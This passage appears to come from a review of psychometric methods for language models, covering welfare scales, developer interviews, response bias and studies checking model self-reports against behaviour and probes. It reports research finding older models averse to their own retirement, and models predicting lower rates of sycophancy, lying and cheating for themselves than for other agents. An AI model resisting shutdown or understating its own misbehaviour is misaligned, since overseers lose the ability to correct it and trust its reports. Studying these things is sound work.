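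The scores for the plain prompt may not be a good baseline. Half of the items are reverse-keyed, so a model that gives the same number every time scores 168, and three of the four models scored within ten points of that. Those three may have been giving cautious, neutral answers to isolated questions about their well-being, as GPT-4 may have done when Salecha and colleagues presented personality items one at a time. If so, an additional task might make a model's answers less cautious without changing anything that could be called well-being.

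The experimenters were struck that the answers stayed coherent within each condition while moving so much between conditions, and compared this to a radio jumping from one station to another. Their coherence test required answers within a subscale not to vary too widely after reverse-scoring. A model that answers 4 to everything would pass, so for models near the midpoint, passing is weak evidence of a coherent self-description. It is better evidence for Sonnet 3.7, whose score of 253 after the dialogue is far too high to come from a habit of neutral answers.

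Every model's score changed, but the differences between models stayed fairly stable. If we treat the conditions as instruments and leave out the flowers, the variance in the average scores is about 519 between models, 64 between conditions and 161 for the interaction. The intraclass correlation is about .70 for absolute agreement and .76 for consistency. Both are far higher than Hung's .051 for a single instrument, but the comparison favors these results because the Ryff total combines 42 items, the averages cover about 20 runs, and the additions changed one questionnaire instead of replacing it with another. With only four models, the confidence interval for the consistency form runs from about .36 to .98.

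The same experiment compared stated preferences with behaviour. The Claude models first described the topics they would most like to discuss, then explored a virtual building where one room held letters on those topics. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism. The table shows what share of the letters each model read were in its preferred room, averaged over ten sessions. Reading evenly across the four rooms would give 25%.

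| Condition | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 42% | 55% | 26% |
| Preferred room costs ten times as much as criticism | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Criticism pays ten times as much as the preferred room | 33% | 25% | 19% |

Stated preferences matched behaviour for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 when the choice was free, but not for Sonnet 3.7. Adding prices and rewards removed most of Sonnet 4's preference. That preference may have been weak, but the models also sometimes misunderstood the task. The two Sonnet models often concluded that they had read every letter when many remained, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it still had plenty. Overall, the experimenters found the agreement between their measures encouraging, but were unsure whether they had measured welfare.

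### Interviews by developers

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and publishing the answers. It also interviews new models about their circumstances and reports the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. The newest card is for Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its welfare assessment held few surprises.

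Anthropic reports that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, rated its own sentiment in automated interviews highly consistently and in line with other recent models. According to the card for Claude Opus 5, that model's sentiment was among the highest and most consistent of any model Anthropic had evaluated.

High consistency shows that the ratings are not mostly random, but it gives little indication of how they would change in another format. Opus 4 was also very consistent on the Ryff scale until it was asked for a code block. The Opus 5 card allows a more useful comparison. The interview ratings were among the highest on record, while the model's affect in training, deployment and behavioural audits was only neutral to mildly positive. The two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the interviews would probably get a more positive impression.

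Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used interviews and what Anthropic calls emotion probes. *Section 5*, a summary of that assessment, also lists task-preference tests and monitoring of affect in deployment. These methods differ from each other much more than forced choice differs from self-prediction, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than many more interviews. To estimate a generalisability coefficient, a developer would have to apply all of them to the same set of models and outcomes.

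In the Opus 5 assessment, the model's answer changed with context. It put the chance that it was a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, at 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the estimate fell to between 15% and 35% when the model could read the draft system card and extensive internal documents. That drop of 6 to 26 points is about as much as the 17-point gap between the two models. Mowshowitz calls this stacking the deck. A more charitable reading is that a probability estimate should change when someone provides relevant evidence, whereas a report about whether one feels content need not.

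Outside groups also conduct interviews. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, presents evidence that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. It would be worth checking that the trend appears in more than one format before explaining it. In Hung's study, shutdown had a coefficient of only .305 and weight deletion had zero, although older and newer Claude models may differ more than Hung's five models do. An easy first test would be to give both generations a forced choice and a ramp about retirement and see whether the newer models are less averse on both.

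## Scales derived from models' own answers

The instruments compared so far measure properties that researchers chose in advance, such as extraversion or aversion to shutdown. Researchers can instead build scales from answers that rise and fall together across many models. This approach depends on factor analysis, which is also the standard way to check whether a human scale still works with a new kind of respondent.

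### Factors, loadings and invariance

Factor analysis starts with the correlations between items and looks for a smaller number of unobserved variables, or factors, that could have produced them. With two factors, the model for an answer is

x = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + ε

where f₁ and f₂ are the respondent's levels on the factors and ε is error. The loadings, λ₁ and λ₂, show how strongly the item reflects each factor. If everything is standardised and the factors are unrelated, a loading is the correlation between item and factor, and two items correlate at the sum of the products of their loadings. Here is an invented example:

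| Item | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | .8 | 0 |
| Don't talk a lot | −.7 | 0 |
| Worry about things | 0 | .8 |
| Keep my cool | 0 | −.7 |

The first two items correlate at −.56, as do the last two, and the two pairs are unrelated. Psychologists hope for this pattern, in which each item loads on only one factor and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign.

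Suppose respondents also differ in how readily they agree, and this gives every item a loading of .5 on a third factor, which adds .25 to every correlation. If they differed only in this, all four items would correlate positively and the analysis would find a single factor, regardless of the items' content. One strong factor can therefore reflect either a single trait or differences in how readily respondents agree.

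An exploratory factor analysis estimates all the loadings, while a confirmatory one sets some of them to zero in advance and tests how well the resulting factor model fits the data. By a common standard, the fit is good when the CFI index is at least .95 and the RMSEA index is at most .06. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sums of the items that have the most variance.

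Measurement invariance means that respondents with the same trait level give the same distribution of answers regardless of group. For an item x = ν + λθ + ε, where θ is the trait level, both the loading λ and the intercept ν must be equal across groups. If λ differs, a one-point difference in the trait produces different score differences in the two groups. If λ is equal but ν is half a point higher for models, a model scores half a point higher on average than a person with the same trait level. A claim like "GPT-4 is more conscientious than people" requires both to be equal.

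### Human scales with model respondents

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. It compared the models' answers to 50 personality items with those of about a million people. Its measure of agreement bias, which equals twice b, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, so b was 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the others. Even GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of the people.

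The researchers then had each model complete a 60-item Big Five inventory as 100 different personas. None of the models reproduced the five factors found in people, and alpha did not reveal this. When Llama 2 could see its earlier answers, its average alpha was .94, higher than the human .87, but a factor model with one factor per trait fitted its answers very badly, with a CFI of .49. The human answers also fell short of the standard for CFI (.79), and GPT-4's did about as well (.78). Dividing each trait into three narrower ones improved the human fit to .90 but lowered GPT-4's to .55.

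The study's personas are a weakness because they consisted of facts such as being a vegan or working in marketing, which gave the models little basis for varying on five separate traits.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, avoided this problem by comparing 244 actual models from 49 families. They first found that the original human items did not suit language models but some adapted ones did, and they used the best adapted inventory. Differences between models still accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits correlated at .92 or more, effectively forming a single trait. Rewriting the items was therefore not enough to recover the human trait structure, so the problem isn't only that human items describe things models don't do, such as going to parties.

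Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions suggested that training had moved scores toward socially desirable traits. Such a shift could produce the collapse by raising or lowering all the traits together. In *LLMs Aren’t Human* (2026), the same team argues that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

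Plisiecki and colleagues used their archive of 50 models and 45 questionnaires to look for dimensions other than the five human factors that might describe how models differ. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting its items by their loadings on the first factor, and then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. With 50 models, the first component would explain only roughly 8% if the scores were unrelated, so the questionnaires clearly share some variance. For the individual answers, the first component explained less, about 19%.

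To interpret the component, the researchers also asked each model to answer as a typical human. This lowered the variance between models on a typical item by 61%, and items about mental imagery and inner speech had some of the largest drops. The models apparently have similar ideas about people but describe themselves differently. The researchers called the component the Pinocchio Axis and interpreted it as the extent to which a model presents itself as having experiences.

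A revision in October 2026 is more cautious. Three psychology students rated 300 of the items on six properties, without seeing any model's answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and items that make the respondent look good tended to correlate negatively. The link with desirability was stronger (−.41, against .23 for inner life). Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation between items. A high score therefore seems to mean agreeing with unflattering statements as well as statements about inner life.

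The numbering of the answer scales probably causes part of the remaining confusion. Nine of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from two questionnaires, the BIS/BAS scales on sensitivity to reward and punishment and the Ryff well-being scale. Both normally assign 1 to the strongest agreement. With that numbering, a negative correlation on "I often act on the spur of the moment" means that high scorers agree with it, just as they agree with the items that have the strongest positive correlations. The numbering doesn't affect the models' overall scores, but it could distort the analysis of the students' ratings, which uses the signs of these correlations.

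### The Pinocchio Inventory

In a separate paper, Plisiecki and colleagues put all the answers on a common agreement scale and reanalysed them. When they split the models into random halves or changed the prompt, two components reappeared, while a third was close to noise. They rotated the two components so that each had its own set of items. Rotation changes the loadings but not the fit.

The first set contains claims assistants learn to avoid, such as feeling distress, losing control, being lazy and wanting power. The second describes an inner life that assistants may claim, including warmth, absorption in stories, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning. The researchers propose that post-training adds the second kind of self-description and restricts the first.

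A pattern found in one set of answers may be a coincidence of the items used, so the researchers wrote a new questionnaire to test it. It has 24 items per scale, four of them reverse-keyed, and each item has three forms that share no sentences. The first uses the original wording, the second paraphrases it, and the third describes a different sign of the same thing.

| Form | Distress item | Inner-life item |
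|---|---|---|
| Original | Unable to relax | It doesn't take much to evoke a happy response in me. |
| Paraphrase | I find it hard to relax. | Even little things can make me happy. |
| New sign | My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong. | I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason. |

The full battery repeats two items exactly to measure noise and includes two pairs of opposite items to measure agreement bias. Each item runs in a fresh context at a temperature of 1.

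The researchers gave all three forms to the 41 models from the archive that were still available. Alpha ranged from .82 to .94. Scores on the same scale correlated at .84 between forms, while scores on different scales correlated at .27. This comparison is more informative than alpha because the forms share no wording that could make their scores agree. If agreement bias affects both scales equally, it contributes equally to both correlations, and the difference of .57 must come from something specific to each scale. The .27 correlation could still understate the bias if models that claim more warmth claim less distress, since that would lower the correlation between different scales.

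Scores from the original wording correlated at .93 with scores from the same items in the earlier archive. The researchers give the interval as eight months, but it must have been shorter for some models, because the retest took place in July 2026 and the name mistral-small-2603 suggests a March release. The exact interval hardly matters, though, because single items agreed about as well across the interval (.56) as within one sitting (.53).

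This stability also holds only when the prompt stays the same. When the prompt asked models to answer in terms of their own functional equivalents of human states, their distress scores correlated at .60 with those from the ordinary prompt, and their inner-life scores at .43. The models would therefore rank quite differently under the two prompts.

For the final 48-item Pinocchio Inventory, the researchers chose the best of three wordings for each item. To check that the chosen items hadn't done well by chance, they repeated the selection on random halves of the models and scored the other half. Alpha was still .92 and .90. They then gave the inventory to 206 open-weight models, of which 183 answered enough items to score. Alpha was lower in this group, at .76 for distress and .84 for inner life, and many of the models were small.

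The larger sample included 67 models in both base and post-trained versions. Inner-life scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of .20 after post-training and increased in 62 of the 67 pairs. Distress scores rose by only .04, and the direction of the change varied between developers. Larger models had lower distress scores than smaller ones, but only after post-training (the correlation between size and distress was −.42, against +.11 among base models). The researchers hadn't predicted this relationship and say it needs confirming on new models.

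### How much of the scores is agreement

In the 206-model study, the two scales correlated at .36. Plisiecki and colleagues attribute this to a shared tendency to agree, which they measure with two pairs of opposite statements. One pair is "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed", and the other is a positive and a negative statement about oneself. A model that agrees with both statements in a pair gets a high acquiescence index.

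A partial correlation estimates how two scores would correlate among models with the same index. If the scales correlate with the index at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at r, it is

(r − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The paper reports a correlation of about .6 between raw scores and agreement. If the correlation is .583 for both scales, the partial correlation between them is (.36 − .34)/(1 − .34) = .03, which matches the reported figure. The researchers conclude that distress claims and inner-life claims are separate once agreement is controlled for.

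However, an index based on four answers is noisy, so it removes only part of the bias. The exact repeats in this sample correlated at only .25 and .49. If real differences in agreement made up 70% of the variance in the index, a perfect index would leave a correlation of about −.24 between warmth and distress, instead of .03. Models that score higher on self-reported warmth would then tend to score lower on self-reported distress, as one would expect from training toward a pleasant character.

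The index may also remove too much. A model that denies having feelings would reject both halves of the first pair and also score low on both scales. When the researchers subtract response style, they could therefore be subtracting some of what they set out to measure, the tendency to claim experience.

More reverse-keyed items would reduce the need for a correction. When only four of a scale's 24 items are reverse-keyed, two thirds of the bias remains. The reverse-keyed inner-life items are also odd opposites of a warm inner life. For example, a model could reject "Society would be better off if people had less free time" for reasons unrelated to its inner life.

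Although there are few reverse-keyed items, they allow a rough estimate of how post-training changed response bias. Agreement rose by roughly .09 on average for the distress items and by .22 for the reverse-keyed ones, which describe calm and self-control. Half the sum of these changes is the change in bias, about .16. Half the difference, distress minus reverse-keyed, is the change in the trait, about −.06. A bias of .16 would add about .10 to each scale. On this estimate, half of the .20 rise in inner-life scores is a shift toward agreement, and distress claims fell slightly after correcting for that shift. This matches the shift toward desirable traits that Zierahn and colleagues found.

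The change in bias may not come from post-training. Base models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers restricted their output to the numbers on the answer scale, while most post-trained models answered freely in a chat. A tendency to choose low numbers under the restricted format would look the same as an increase in agreement after training.

The inventory also doesn't meet the standards that critics apply to human scales. A two-factor model fits better than a one-factor model, but its CFI is .90 and its RMSEA .10, and the two factors correlate at .83 before any correction for acquiescence. The inventory is not invariant between base and post-trained models, mainly because the distress items load more weakly in base models. The inner-life loadings are almost equal, so comparing the two groups on that factor is safer, though equal loadings don't guarantee equal intercepts. The inventory's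 web page, *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, advises caution with models that have an extreme acquiescence index.

### Answering as oneself and as a typical person

Plisiecki and colleagues also compared how models answer the distress items for themselves and for a typical human, and they call the difference the self/human gap. Among the 41 models, the quarter with the lowest distress scores averaged .19 for themselves and .47 for a human. The highest quarter averaged .54 and .58. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored .47 with almost no gap, while the released assistant scored .08 with a gap of .37.

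A large gap shows that the model can describe distress, but not whether its denial of distress is accurate. The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that training blocks the first-person claim, since the model can produce the same content for someone else. However, a calm person who knows that other people worry would show the same gap.

The gap correlates with the distress score at between −.84 and −.94 across the three forms, but this adds little evidence. The gap is the human answer minus the model's own, so it automatically grows as the model's own score falls. In this sample, the human answers varied only 40% as much as the models' own. With those spreads, the correlation would be about −.93 even if the two sets of answers were unrelated. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation is partly mechanical and rely on the averages instead.

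The averages help show who the respondent is. The weights are the same in both conditions, and only the prompt changes. A low distress score therefore describes the character that answers when the prompt names no one else, which for a released model is usually the Assistant, and not everything the network can express. For a base model, even the ordinary prompt is ambiguous, because post-training hasn't established a character for it to answer as. The change from base to post-trained scores may be more like a new respondent appearing than an existing one changing its answers. Plisiecki and colleagues likewise treat the scores as response policies shaped by training, and recommend the inventory for auditing how models present themselves, not for judging whether they have experiences.

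### Individuality in word ratings

Kriegmair and Wulff avoid the question of what a model's "I" refers to by having models rate words instead of themselves. Their analysis of 74.9 million ratings also estimates bias without reverse-keyed items. It splits the ratings into what the models have in common, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, what is specific to each model's rating of a given word, and noise.

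On a questionnaire worded in one direction, a model's average score reflects both its trait and its bias. Kriegmair and Wulff attribute the whole average to bias and look for individuality only in the pattern across words. This keeps a constant bias from affecting the result, but it also discards any real difference in level. If one model sincerely judged everything to be more morally significant than the others did, they would count that as bias.

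The part of the ratings that models agreed on accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the part specific to individual models accounted for 16.9%. Each model rated fourteen qualities. A model's deviations on thirteen of them predicted its deviations on the remaining one 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as other models' deviations did.

Some of the individual part could still be response style, because the analysis removes only a constant shift. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than others do will deviate upward on high-rated words and downward on low-rated ones. If models typically stretched or compressed the agreed ratings by 30%, this would account for about 3 of the 16.9 percentage points. Misreading a scale would have a larger effect. The prompt for arousal ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, so a model that gave exciting words high numbers would differ greatly from the others.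 Arousal had the second-largest individual part, at 22.6%. Repeating the ratings with the labels reversed would show whether misreading contributed.

### Artefact or disposition

Meyer and colleagues, whose study of 56 models is the main case for treating profiles as artefacts, ask whether they have found "an instrument problem or a model problem". Human scales may be wrong for models, or models may have no stable dispositions to measure. Meyer and colleagues leave the question open and call the word-rating approach a promising first step, so they are less opposed to model-specific scales than their title suggests. Plisiecki and colleagues cite the artefact study as a reason to stop using human scales for models. Both groups hold that a model's score on a human questionnaire doesn't show a human trait, and that researchers have to measure response bias rather than assume it is absent.

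Meyer and colleagues differ from the Pinocchio programme over how to treat answers that bias may have shaped. They want balanced instruments or a model that separates bias from trait, and consider consistency uninformative without either. The Pinocchio programme found its dimensions in questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items. In that original pool, the distress dimension correlated at .89 with acquiescence, so the researchers added reverse-keyed items and opposites to the inventory. By Meyer and colleagues' standard, these additions are an improvement but not a solution. The agreement between forms is good evidence that models differ in some stable way beyond a single tendency to agree, but it doesn't establish how much of each score this difference explains.

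A model that accepts every statement about tension, joy and inner speech may be agreeing out of habit or presenting itself as something that has experiences, and the two are unusually hard to separate on this subject. Reverse-keyed distress items can't distinguish them, because a claim to remain calm is also a claim about an inner life. Items that deny experience altogether could, such as "Words like 'tense' and 'calm' don't describe anything about me". A model that agrees out of habit would accept these too, while one that presents itself as having experiences would reject them.

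## Studies that check self-reports against behaviour and internal states

To find out whether a model's description of itself is accurate, researchers have to compare its answers with something else, such as what it does for users or what happens inside the network while it responds. This is true even if the questionnaire is free of response bias.

### How unreliability limits a correlation

These comparisons usually end in a correlation between two imperfect measures, and random error in either one pulls the correlation toward zero. Let a questionnaire score be X = T + E, as before, and a rating of behaviour be Y = U + F, with its own long-run average U and error F. If the errors are independent, they add to the variances of X and Y but not to their covariance. It follows that

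corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) · √(reliability of X · reliability of Y)

The correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because the correlation between their true scores can't exceed 1. Charles Spearman's 1904 correction divides the observed correlation by this square root to estimate the correlation between error-free measures. Suppose a self-report scale has a reliability of .965, ratings of behaviour have a reliability of .62, and the two correlate at −.14. The maximum correlation is √(.965 × .62) = .77, and the corrected correlation is −.14/.77 = −.18.

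Spearman's correction adjusts only for random error. In the earlier example of ten forward-keyed items, alpha was .94 although the trait accounted for only 16% of the variance in scores. That scale would correlate at √.16 = .40 with a perfect measure of the trait, and the correction would raise this only to .41. The balanced version was less reliable (.71) but would correlate at √.71 = .84 with the trait, which the correction would raise to 1. A very reliable score can therefore mostly reflect something other than the trait, and correcting for unreliability doesn't reveal this.

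### Self-descriptions and rated behaviour in 25 models

Ai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, asked models to rate 180 personality statements and then to say which of two opposite actions they would take in a matching situation. The rank correlation between the two sets of answers averaged .22 in five models, with GPT-4 highest at .56, and .78 in 16 people. But the second set of answers is also self-report, because the models only said what they would do. The statements also came from human personality tests, which may describe the wrong traits for models.

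Contreras addressed both problems in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about things that language models visibly do, such as refusing requests, hedging, apologising and adding unrequested detail. Of these, 240 are statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and about half of these statements are reverse-keyed. The other 60 items describe a user's message and offer four possible responses. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times in fresh contexts, at a temperature of 1.

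Factor analysis of the statements produced five scales with 100 items in total. The scales measure responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user), deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity. Their internal reliability was excellent, with an alpha of at least .93 on every scale and correlations of at least .965 between scores from the first 15 runs and scores from the other 15.

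To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 realistic user requests, five times each. Three language-model judges rated all 2,500 responses on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the self-reports, human ratings and judges' ratings correlate across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and humans, corrected |
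|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |

Self-reports correlated with human ratings at .09 on average (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Even the upper limit would be only about .27 after correction. With 25 models, the confidence intervals for individual scales are wide, so the average is much stronger evidence than most of the individual results.

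The self-reports failed most convincingly on guardedness, because human raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters placed it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but the raters placed it slightly above average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. The corrected correlation is .71, but the uncorrected interval runs from −.18 to .70, and dividing it by the same ceiling puts the upper limit well above 1. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12), whereas human ratings predicted this better (.44). If the exception is real, self-reports may reflect how much models add without being asked, such as disclaimers and offers of further help, but only weakly reflect how long their answers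 are.

Contreras found that two kinds of self-report disagreed with each other, even before any comparison with behaviour. Models rated general statements about themselves and also answered scenario items on the same topics by picking a response from a list. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07, so a model's general description of itself did not predict which responses it would pick. Each topic had only five scenario items, so the scenario scores were probably noisy, but they would have to be almost entirely noise to hide a strong relationship across all twelve topics.

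On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by language-model judges but only .18 with ratings by people, even though both groups had rated the same models' responses. Contreras found that length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't explain the correlation with the judges' ratings. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = .04, without correction for multiple tests), so it may not replicate. Still, a study that checked self-reports only against other language models' ratings could miss their weak agreement with people's ratings and conclude that the self-reports are valid.

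The behavioural measure is also limited, because twenty requests are a small sample of what a model does and four per scale may be too few to bring out a cautious model's caution. That could weaken every correlation in the table, but it wouldn't explain why people and judges agreed so much better with each other than with the self-reports.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Questionnaires about prejudice make the practical risk clearer, because a developer might use a good score as a reason to release a model. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three established tests: the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models answered each item separately, in five runs at their default temperatures. The researchers then changed the prompt in three ways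 and counted how many answers stayed the same. These are averages over the published figures for the 17 models:

| Change to the prompt | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your answer:" becomes "Your answer?" | .92 | .89 | .88 |
| Item reworded | .57 | .62 | .63 |
| Answer options reversed | .65 | .62 | .58 |

Jung and colleagues consider the rewording results acceptable, because most models were about as consistent as the 144 people who answered both versions. They consider the results for reversed options poor, because reversing them shouldn't affect the answer.

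The punctuation test helps to separate order effects from ordinary randomness. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 98% of its answers on the sexism test when the punctuation changed but only 19% when the options were reversed, so the order clearly mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64% of its answers on the racism test after the punctuation change and 70% after the reversal. Its answers were noisy, but reversing the options does not seem to have added to the noise.

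The researchers measured behaviour with tasks that resemble real use. Models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour on every construct. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the task.

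Unreliable measures of behaviour can't explain this. The published averages and standard deviations over five runs give a reliability for a model's average of about .83 for the letters and .99 for the neighbourhoods. Even if reliability were lower, correcting for it couldn't turn a negative correlation into a positive one.

The tasks may not measure what their names suggest, though. The sexism score counts stereotyped words in the letters, and its list of "communal" words includes "him" and "her". "Her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his", so a letter about a woman contains more communal words for purely grammatical reasons. A model's sexism score would then depend partly on how often it uses a pronoun instead of the candidate's name.

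Model size could explain the negative correlation for racism. Within a family, larger models tended to get better scores on the racism test but recommended more unequal neighbourhoods. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, made almost no distinction between Black and white users, but a model that small may have ignored the user's race because it ignored most of the prompt. The correlation does mean that a good test score is no reassurance about a model's behaviour. Because the group was so mixed, though, it doesn't mean that a better score predicts worse behaviour among equally capable models.

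The three tests did agree with one another. Sexism scores correlated with racism scores at .47, as theory and human data predict. With only 17 models, the interval around that figure extends to about zero. But even a more certain correlation would be compatible with the tests' failure to match behaviour, because a model that has learned to reject prejudiced statements will reject them on both tests.

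### Whose behaviour a self-description predicts

A model that wrongly reports how cautious it is compared with others might still predict when it is likely to go wrong. Blandfort and Pawar tested such predictions in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They divided each evaluation into conditions, such as academic subjects in the sycophancy evaluation, where the score is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The model predicted its own rate for every condition, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

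A positive correlation alone wouldn't show self-knowledge. If every assistant gives in more often on law than on arithmetic, a model can predict its own behaviour from general knowledge about assistants. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared self-predictions with predictions made without knowledge of the particular model. The table gives averages over twelve model configurations, including three frontier models both with and without reasoning.

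| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | .24 |
| The model, shown the items and asked about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves, shown the items | .35 |
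| Average measured behaviour of other models | .53 |

Asking a model for predictions about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Split halves of the repeated predictions correlated at .8 to .95, so random variation in the answers can't explain the weak results.

Other models' answers did better than the model's own, but averaging gives them an advantage, because it cancels mistakes that only one model makes. The identity-transfer test is fairer. It takes the predictions that model A made about itself and correlates them with the behaviour of model A, then with the behaviour of models B, C and so on. If A knows something particular about itself, its answers should fit A best. If it is describing assistants in general, they should fit every model about equally well. On average, the answers fitted the speaker at .27 and other models at .25. (The .27 is slightly higher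 than the .24 in the table because this test skips constant predictions, which the table counts as zero.)

This null result would mean little if all the models behaved alike. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour the other models' average fails to predict:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. Dividing by c corrects for this noise, as Spearman's correction does. The share was about .04 for answering knowledge questions correctly, where the same subjects are hard for all models, and about .97 for following company policy as a customer-service agent. Self-predictions from the exact items correlated with behaviour at .43 on the knowledge questions and .11 on the policy task, so they were more accurate where almost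 none of the behaviour was particular to the model. The policy task is also harder to predict, since it involves a long interaction and the model saw only the beginning, but one would expect the same pattern if the self-predictions came from generic knowledge.

Some of the failure arises because models tend not to admit bad behaviour. When asked how often it would give up a correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject, which sounds like a statement of policy and doesn't show which subjects are riskier. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When the question was about answering correctly, naming the model raised the prediction instead. Asking models in which of two situations they were more likely to fail meant they did not have to admit a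 rate, and it raised the correlation to .22, though this is still about what generic knowledge would give.

After accounting for the other models' average behaviour, the researchers still found a correlation of .12 between predictions from the exact items and the model's own behaviour, a slight sign that the predictions were partly specific to the model. They also examined response bias by measuring how much more often four models affirmed a behaviour when "yes" was the affirming answer than when "no" was. Models differ a lot in this gap, yet Gemma and Qwen predicted their own gaps with a correlation of .76 before any special training. The correlation was .46 for Llama and slightly negative for DeepSeek.

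A model may not need self-knowledge to predict that it will often answer yes. If reading a set of items makes it likely to answer yes, the same tendency could make it predict many yes answers. Blandfort and Pawar saw a similar effect in an earlier round of tests, when they asked models to predict how another named model would do on knowledge questions. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own behaviour (.28) better than the named model's (.21).

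Training the four models on records of their own answers improved their predictions of the gap, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed the gap itself, most of all in Llama, so a model trained this way can end up partly describing how it behaved before the training.

### Self-ratings and what happens inside the network

Behaviour can't confirm a model's reports of feelings, but these reports can also be compared with the network's internal activity. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared numeric self-ratings with probes, which are formulas that estimate a property from the numbers a network computes while processing text. To build a probe for happiness, they told a model to answer neutral questions as someone happy and then as someone sad, averaged its internal activity in each case, and took the difference. This difference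 defines a direction, and the further new activity lies along it, the higher the happiness score.

The researchers built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, in a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the model how happy (or interested, focused or impulsive) it was right now, from 0 to 9. They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

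Ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading of the response that the model had just written. When the probe reading was one standard deviation higher, the rating was only .02 to .11 standard deviations higher, depending on the concept. Error in the probes is unlikely to explain this weak relationship. Even if half of the variance in a probe were noise, Spearman's correction would raise .11 only to about .16. Over the ten turns, self-rated wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for all three fell.

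The ratings followed the probe much better when the model was about to answer the question, with associations of .09 to .33. Among the combinations of model and concept with a significant positive association, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking the question disturbs the state being measured, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations.

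The probe readings did shift by that much, but the shift may not reflect a change in the model's affective state. A question about the length of the previous response moved the probes just as much. Preparing to output a single digit is very different from starting an ordinary reply, and this alone could shift the readings. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe after the question may partly pick up the number the model is about to give, because it reads the same computation that produces the rating.

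When the experimenters pushed a model's internal activity along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. So models use this information when they answer, but they don't keep the concepts separate. A rating was more strongly linked to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, where picking probes at random would give 8. Wellbeing did best, with its own probe ranking first in five of the eight models. A model's ratings of its own state also correlated with its ratings of the user's state almost as closely as with its ratings of "the assistant".

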